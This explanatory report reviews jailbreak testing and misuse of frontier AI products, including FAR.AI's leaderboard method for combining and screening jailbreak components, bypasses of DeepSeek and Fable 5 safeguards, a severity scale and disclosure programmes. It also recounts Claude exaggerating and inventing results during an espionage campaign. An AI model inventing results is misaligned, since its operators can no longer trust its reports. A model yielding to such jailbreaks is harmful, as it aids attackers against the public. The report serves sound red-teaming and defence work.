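In *AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the non-profit FAR.AI in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies through the interfaces that programmers use. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

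The team assembled 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are plainly malicious, and the other half are technical requests with little legitimate use, however they are worded. Outside specialists reviewed the technical requests.

To build the attacks, the team collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software generated 1,000 random combinations, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. The team first tested each combination on eight goals per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tested it on 24 new goals, and if it worked on half of those, they tested it on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 goals in any one of the five domains, even if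 it failed in the others.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 hand-built combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. More than three-quarters of the hand-built combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and nearly half worked on Gemini, although the red-teamer hadn't tailored them to any model. The conditions differed slightly because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best, ran at a lower reasoning setting in the first round. A lower setting usually makes a model easier to jailbreak, so this should have hurt their results.

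Timm and colleagues also sent each goal to the models ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the provider blocked the request before the model answered. The figures below are averages over the two halves of the set.

| Blocked before the model answered | Biological | Chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 1% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 1% | 0% |
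| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 39% | 0% |

These filters probably account for part of the ranking. In biology, where all four products blocked most requests, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of them. In cyber, it found universal jailbreaks only for the two products that blocked nothing. But GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no chemical requests at this stage and still resisted every attack, so its trained refusals or later checks must have stopped the attacks.

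A company's safeguards can also improve in one domain but not in others. Ten of the hand-built combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Some fairly reliable jailbreaks may have gone uncounted on every model, even where the count was zero. Three automated graders, all using a small OpenAI model, had to agree that an answer complied, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of the goals would appear to work on about 69%, below the 75% needed to count.

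### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing the money it spent attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 on Gemini. The average is undefined if a search finds no jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what one sensible attacker would spend before finding a first universal jailbreak. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and gives the survivors a full test of 103 requests. The full test is that long because a combination that works on a few requests may just have been lucky. The expected cost is

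cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*N*/*W*) × *r*

where *c* is the average price of a request, *s* is the share of combinations that survive the first screen, *N* is the number of combinations, and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests. The last factor, *r*, corrects for near-duplicates. Ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ideas, so *r* rises above 1 when the successful combinations resemble one another.

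Suppose a request costs 10 cents and one combination in ten passes the screen. Testing a combination then costs $1.75 on average. If 20 combinations in 1,000 would pass both tests, the attacker needs about 50 tries, which cost $87.50. If *r* is 1.5, the estimate rises to about $131.

When no combination works, FAR.AI uses the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, up to about three in every 1,000 combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. At that rate, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average, and if each try cost $43, the search would cost about $14,200. This figure is a lower bound because the true rate may be lower, which would make the search cost more, or zero, in which case this method would never succeed.

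The bound applies to the average cost of a search, so a lucky attacker would pay less than the bound. If three combinations in 1,000 worked, about one attacker in four would find one within the first 100 tries, for around $4,300. The bound also applies only to combinations of FAR.AI's components, and someone who searches in a different way may spend much more or much less. The cost of building the toolkit isn't included for any of the models.

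FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varied more than a hundredfold compares a simple average for Grok with a figure from the attacker calculation for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attacker calculation is used for all four models, a universal jailbreak in domains other than biology costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The $14,200 bound is then 69 to 139 times the cost for Grok and 24 to 46 times that for Gemini.

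Even these ratios may be too high. An attacker who first screens each combination on eight requests should spend far less than one who runs the full test on every combination, and for Grok the screen cuts the estimate by a factor of four to seven. But Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 bound with and without the screen. By their formula, if almost every combination failed the screen, the bound with the screen should be nearer $1,100. The order of the models is much more reliable than the exact ratio, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still rank above the other two, and the order held up when the team varied its other assumptions.

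FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes claims that the technical report does not support. It says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew out harmful information in every domain tested, but the report found no universal biology jailbreak for that model. It also names cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, but in the attacker calculation cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed.

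### Why the UK institute broke a model that FAR.AI could not

The AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. A few weeks later, FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations against the same model and found none. Both results can be right because the testers attacked in different ways.

FAR.AI's team wrote each attack in advance and did not change it in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive methods, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. But an adaptive search has to start over for each model, and doing that for thousands of combinations and hundreds of goals would have cost too much.

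The institute's experts adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6 and had much better access than FAR.AI had. OpenAI's fixes before launch may also have helped the model in FAR.AI's test, but they probably don't fully explain the difference, because the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

Developers can prepare for widely known attacks, so a clean result on a fixed test is good evidence that a product will stop somebody who copies methods from the internet, but weak evidence that it will stop an expert who has several days to try.

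A contest in November 2026 supports this explanation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on 12 days of public red-teaming against 24 models, in which participants could adapt as they went. The success rate was 0.3% of attempts against the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. However, a break in such a contest may be a single harmful answer, which is much easier to achieve than a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of a domain.

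Even the number of messages in an attack can change the results. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested models with single messages and with longer conversations. Success rates for the two differed by as much as 55 percentage points (for Gemini 3 Pro), and neither type of attack was always more successful. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from showing that models are vulnerable, but its finding that one test can't replace the other agrees with the rest of the evidence. FAR.AI's attacks included some scripted follow-up messages, but its testers never held a real conversation with the model.

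### Google's reply and the limits of the ranking

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that people shouldn't treat the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that counting jailbreaks doesn't measure how dangerous they are. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, and confident but wrong instructions might be useless to an attacker. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that highly capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken. They also argue that the gap between the models is too wide for this to reverse the ranking, which seems likely.

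Shah's objection doesn't explain why Gemini's safeguards failed where two competitors' held. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating system that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed and that could settle such disputes. Like Anthropic's severity scale, it rates jailbreaks by capability gained, breadth and ease of use. FAR.AI's jailbreaks would probably rate highly for ease of use and for breadth within a domain. Their capability rating would depend on accuracy tests that FAR.AI hasn't yet run.

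The leaderboard also gives no credit for answering harmless questions, so a product that blocked everything would come first. Fable 5's classifiers had an unusually wide safety margin in July, so its perfect score could reflect excellent classifiers, heavy over-blocking, or both.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. One of its five tests checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak methods are used. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it provides little evidence about over-blocking of dual-use work such as penetration testing.

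FAR.AI also tested the models only in chats, without tools or long tasks. A product could therefore pass the test and still help an intruder by using tools or carrying out a long task.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies released new models, but it doesn't appear to have published a second edition by early December. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models it tested. Gray Swan's figures are more recent. In its benchmarks, single attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's model still did better than Google's, though by a much smaller margin than in July. The two organisations measure different things, so the smaller margin doesn't show that Google has caught up. Gray Swan also works for developers, including Anthropic, whose bounties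 it ran.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed components can reliably get dangerous help from it in the five domains. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol met the standard against the attacks tested, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 failed.

FAR.AI's standard compares a product with its competitors, whereas the UK institute's five principles leave developers to set their own requirement. A product that fails the standard is open to attacks that other companies already stop with publicly described defences. FAR.AI states that passing doesn't make a model secure.

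If every company's safeguards were poor, all of them could still meet a standard based on current practice, because it doesn't start from an acceptable level of harm. Companies can also train against the listed components, which would make a later pass weaker evidence than the first. FAR.AI held some attacks back, which should help, but it also gave the developers an unredacted report so they could fix their products. That was the responsible choice, but it makes the next edition harder to interpret.

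The differences between companies seem to depend more on how much work they have done on safeguards than on how capable their models are. *State of Jailbreaks*, the talk by the UK institute's Xander Davies, reports that capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues credit the two best results to more than a year of work on layered defences. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had long doubted that such defences could work. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he is now relatively optimistic because of the new monitoring methods and the strong results of OpenAI and Anthropic.

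### Open-weight models

All four models on the leaderboard run on their developers' computers. By contrast, developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without classifiers, account monitoring or access rules. Only the safeguards inside the weights remain, and users can modify the weights to remove trained refusals. If somebody finds a flaw, the developer can fix its own service and future versions but not copies already downloaded.

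A developer can still put filters around a service it hosts itself. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested one such service by sending harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the Chinese developer's official API (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every direct request, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

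One jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro every time and took about 15 minutes of effort. Somebody had shared it on social media for the previous version of the model, and the testers didn't need to change it. DeepSeek had therefore not fixed a publicly known weakness, and any filters on its service didn't stop the attack. V4-Pro would have scored perfectly on a benchmark of undisguised harmful requests. It would be true that the model refuses harmful requests on such a benchmark, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from that about how well it resists misuse.

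Government testers had seen the same weakness in older DeepSeek models. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Weak safeguards are more dangerous in a more capable model, and CAISI (2026) estimated that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best models in capability.

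CAISI's results for another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, show that the wording of a test can affect whether a model refuses. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench. Its safeguards respond to stated bad intent, which an attacker doesn't need to include in a request.

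CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and warns that Z.ai's hosted service might behave differently. It tested the American models with the safeguards that the public gets. This compares a bare model with complete products, as Artificial Analysis also does in its safety index, but it's a fair comparison for misuse because an attacker can choose to run the bare model. CAISI still describes its open-weight results as a lower bound on misuse, since it tried only prompts and didn't alter the weights. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the centre, since renamed CAISSI, has also contributed to a benchmark of whether models help with chemistry that could be used for research or harm.

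The Chinese company Moonshot has tried a safeguard that should survive downloading. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had little protection against cyber misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. The main obstacle was K3's limited skill. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. However, it completed a simulated attack on an undefended company network in one of ten attempts.

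For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed. Moonshot's claim to have reduced the model's hacking skill is therefore true. But the new model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33% and could already complete a network attack occasionally.

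The score measures the model's ability, so it can't show whether K3.1 Pro refuses an intruder's requests. The method's one clear advantage over trained refusals is that no jailbreak can draw out knowledge a model doesn't have. But a defender who needs the missing skill can't get it back by proving who they are. Because Moonshot has published the weights, an attacker might be able to restore the knowledge by training the model further on cyberattack material or supplying the relevant documents with each request. An outside tester could measure how much of the lost 9.5 points each approach restores, and at what cost.

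## Bypasses and misuse reported after release

Once a product is released, its developer no longer decides who attacks it, how long they try or whether they publish the result. Evidence from attacks reported after release is closer to real misuse than a test can be, but much of it comes from people with something at stake. Three days after Claude Fable 5 became public, a reported bypass led the US government to intervene.

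### A disputed jailbreak at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, presumably because the product had switched to Opus 4.8, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent use more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

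Pliny and Anthropic seem to have meant different things by "jailbreak". Pliny got the model to continue after it refused, and trained refusals are one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic counts a bypass as a jailbreak only if it also defeats the separate classifiers and gives meaningful help with a serious harm. Pliny's screenshots don't meet that standard if Anthropic described them correctly, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs to see which model wrote each answer.

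### The suspension

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior US officials that its researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

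On Friday evening, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nolan reports that the US had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

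Accounts conflict about the hours before the order. The White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and had provided no details of the threat. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, called Anthropic "overly confident" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the bypass or pausing access.

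Outsiders weren't sure which bypass had caused the order. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a belief that it was the jailbreak the UK AI Security Institute had announced on launch day. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's method, but couldn't establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company. Without evidence, the suspicion can't count as a case of misuse.

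Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. The UK institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, which supports part of this argument.

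But the government didn't intend to apply the standard to every product. An administration official told Axios that other models were less of a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. So the government was judging the danger partly by what the underlying model could do, while Anthropic was judging it by what the bypass had produced. Anthropic's approach measures the known harm better, but the government's makes more sense if a small bypass is likely to lead to a larger one.

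The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

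This is good evidence that the particular outputs gave an attacker no uplift, but it doesn't establish the most uplift the method could give. If the researchers tried it only on simple flaws, weaker models would do as well. To find the limit, testers would need to use the method on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find and see whether the classifiers stopped it. Anthropic's post doesn't report such a test.

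Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that the model had answered as it should. Moussouris has relevant experience, having built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, but Anthropic gave her the report.

The demonstration code is harder to dismiss because exploit writing is in the high-risk category that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. The classifiers apparently failed in this case, although this seems to have done no harm. Anthropic described only the discovery of minor flaws on 12 June, and it acknowledged the code on 30 June. It called the behaviour borderline and said it involved only routine defensive work.

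### The 99% figure

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The figure measures how well Anthropic repaired one known weakness. It can't be used to estimate the share of all jailbreaks that the product would stop, because Anthropic built the classifier with this technique in mind.

To measure robustness more generally, testers would need variations on the technique that weren't in the classifier's training data, and attackers who could adapt to the classifier. OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6 stopped the jailbreaks the UK institute had reported, but the institute still expected to find similar ones.

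Even for this one technique, up to one attempt in a hundred may get through, so a persistent attacker could still succeed. But Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is broader evidence than the 99% figure, and it comes from the government that had ordered the suspension. But Anthropic published no figures from CAISI's tests, so readers can't tell how hard the researchers tried to bypass the safeguards.

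The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, and even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 uses the technique, and the classifier blocks 99% of these attacks but also 1% of all other requests, it will block about 100 harmless requests for every attack.

The new classifier probably improved security only slightly, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Judging by Anthropic's account of the danger, the classifier helped get the product back on sale more than it made it safer.

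### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In July, Anthropic published a draft of the severity scale that it later used for Fable 5.1. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners worked on the draft, which might have helped in this dispute. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale uses scores on four axes to grade jailbreaks for cyber misuse from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

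| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort someone who knows the technique needs to mount an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
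| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help with an intrusion, but only works in the hands of an expert in prompting, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

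If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however public or easy to use it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can't lower this level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak works on only one target but reveals a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix the weakness soon.

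Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the scale treats uplift. A jailbreak that lets a model find that flaw today is rated CJS-0 because it adds no capability, but the same output would have scored higher in December 2021.

On this reasoning, Amazon's bypass would probably also be rated CJS-0, since weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's report. But an assessor who considered what the technique might produce on harder targets could rate it higher. Using the scale, the two sides would have answered the same questions, though they might still have disagreed about the capability gain.

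### Arguments about the scale

Because no developer can prevent every jailbreak, there is a case for a common scale to rate how serious each one is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares jailbreaks with software vulnerabilities, which the security industry learned to rank with a standard scoring system, CVSS, so that organisations could decide what to fix first. A shared scale could also help governments decide when a jailbreak justifies intervention. Without one, "Fable 5 has been jailbroken" could mean that someone got a mildly rude answer or a working attack on a power station.

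One difficulty is that the developer may assign the scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale but point out that developers like to boast of surviving outside tests, which gives them a reason to understate severity. The rule against lowering the level helps only after someone has scored the axes. A developer that scores the capability gain as zero can stop there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and companies to publish how often they overrule that expert.

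The scale's treatment of secrecy is also questionable. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets a discoverability score of zero, even if it took only a few hours to find. Another skilled team might find it the next day. It would be safer to score the effort needed to find a technique separately from whether its first discoverer has kept it confidential.

A further problem is that the capability baseline includes other widely available models, so a jailbreak of one company's product is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. This is correct for the individual attacker, who gains nothing from the better-protected product. But if several companies released such models, the score for each new jailbreak would fall while the total danger rose. The scale is therefore much more useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first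 than for judging whether the industry as a whole is safe.

### How researchers report jailbreaks

A severity score is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific programmes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms require participants to get its consent before discussing any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. A researcher who finds a method that works on several companies' products may therefore not be free to warn the other companies.

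Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it launched after the suspension, is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure, since the risk from biological weapons isn't obviously smaller.

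Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which don't let a researcher track a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

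Companies may have a legal reason not to reply to these reports, because a record that a developer knew about a danger could later help someone sue it for negligence. Researchers also face legal risks, because looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a product's terms of use.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected company and publish statistics on severity and repair times. Researchers could publish their findings after a limited period. Their proposal is based on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

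The main doubt is whether jailbreaks can be fixed as cleanly as software bugs. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each claim may hold for different jailbreaks. If close variations still work when the waiting period ends, publishing the original could help attackers, so a clearing house would need to retest the product before releasing details.

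Gleave has an interest in the outcome, since his organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers. But under the rules he and Barton-Cooper describe, some known jailbreaks stay secret and others never reach the developer, so a short list of published ones isn't evidence that a product has strong safeguards.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, told Nolan that the Fable 5 order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A developer that fears a recall has a reason to search less thoroughly for jailbreaks, or not to record the ones it finds.

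### An espionage campaign in 2025

Developers' threat reports describe actual misuse of a product, rather than the potential misuse that a jailbreak demonstrates. They are based on user accounts that the developers have investigated and usually banned. The best-known case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intruders using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating, banned the intruders' accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

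Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. That percentage doesn't measure uplift, because ordinary hacking software also automates a lot of work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more useful estimate: the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. He also said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people had to do themselves.

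Hallucination hindered the attackers. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that this might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. That is a reasonable guess, but the targets' own defences and Anthropic's bans could also explain it.

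Hallucination will hinder misuse less as models improve. A model that reports its results accurately is more useful to both an accountant and an intruder, so a developer that reduces hallucination needs stronger safeguards against misuse to keep the risk the same.

Security researchers criticised how little evidence Anthropic published. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an attacker's internet addresses that other organisations can search for in their own records. Without these indicators, Murray explains, possible victims couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said the public still didn't know which tasks AI had really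 accelerated, or how often people had to step in.

Outsiders also had no way to catch mistakes in the numbers. In its summary of the report, Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The correction doesn't affect the account of the break-ins.

The reported number of victims also calls for caution. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic reported about 30 targets and only a handful of confirmed intrusions.

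### Threat reports from 2026

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March. They scored each account's risk based on the user's apparent intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

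The increase may be real, because more of the later users wanted help with work inside a network they had already entered. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 56% describes a selected group of people whom Anthropic caught and can't be applied to everyone who misuses Claude.

About 69% of the banned accounts had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. The second group had higher risk scores on average, which a single count of banned accounts would not show.

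Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more serious operations between December 2025 and August 2026. A group whose activity was consistent with Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole email from drone manufacturers. Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. A French-speaking activist tracked 42 political and media organisations and gained internal access to at least 14. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the operations.

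All the cyber cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Across all types of misuse in the report, the only case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model was distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. This is only weak evidence that Fable 5's safeguards work, because Fable 5 was available for only about a quarter of the period the report covers, investigations take time, and Anthropic selected the most notable cases.

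The cases also make Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 less reassuring, because real intruders are already getting substantial help from Opus models.

Google's reports cover attacks that may not have involved its own products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, Google's February 2026 report found that many government-backed groups used AI throughout their attacks, especially to research targets and deceive people. In May, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A criminal had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google thought that discovering it might have prevented the attack.

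Google didn't believe that the attacker had used Gemini, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. If that is right, monitoring Gemini accounts could not have revealed the exploit's origin. Google also investigates break-ins for clients, so it can find attacks made with other companies' models, or with open-weight models that no developer monitors.

### Detected and undetected misuse

When a developer detects misuse, its monitoring has worked, but its refusals and classifiers have already let some of the harmful work through. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic noticed the intruders only after they had used Claude against their targets for some time. A developer that cites its bans as proof of strong safeguards leaves out the misuse that happened before them.

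The number of bans is a poor measure of misuse because it leaves out the cases that monitoring misses. A developer that catches 100 attackers may have caught 90% of about 111 or 10% of 1,000. A rise to 200 the next year could come from more misuse or better detection, and a fall to zero could mean that the developer stopped monitoring.

Stolen accounts make misuse harder to detect. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers. In another case Anthropic describes, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is, such as restricted access and stricter settings for suspicious accounts, work poorly against someone using a trusted customer's key.

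Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing their own discoveries with cases that outsiders found independently. Suppose journalists and security firms identify 20 groups misusing an assistant, and the developer had already caught 15 of them. That suggests a detection rate of about 75%, so if the developer had caught 150 groups altogether, the total would be around 200. The estimated detection rate would be too high if the developer and the outsiders tended to find the same careless groups. Anthropic's report includes at least one case the company initially missed, a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that it first identified after a tip from an outside investigative project.

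How quickly a developer detects misuse matters as much as how often it does. In one of the criminal cases, the attackers went from a single stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the following week would protect later targets but not that company. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-5.6 relied partly on account bans to interrupt an attack before it caused severe harm. To support that argument, a developer would need to publish how long attackers are typically active before it bans them, and how much they have done by then.

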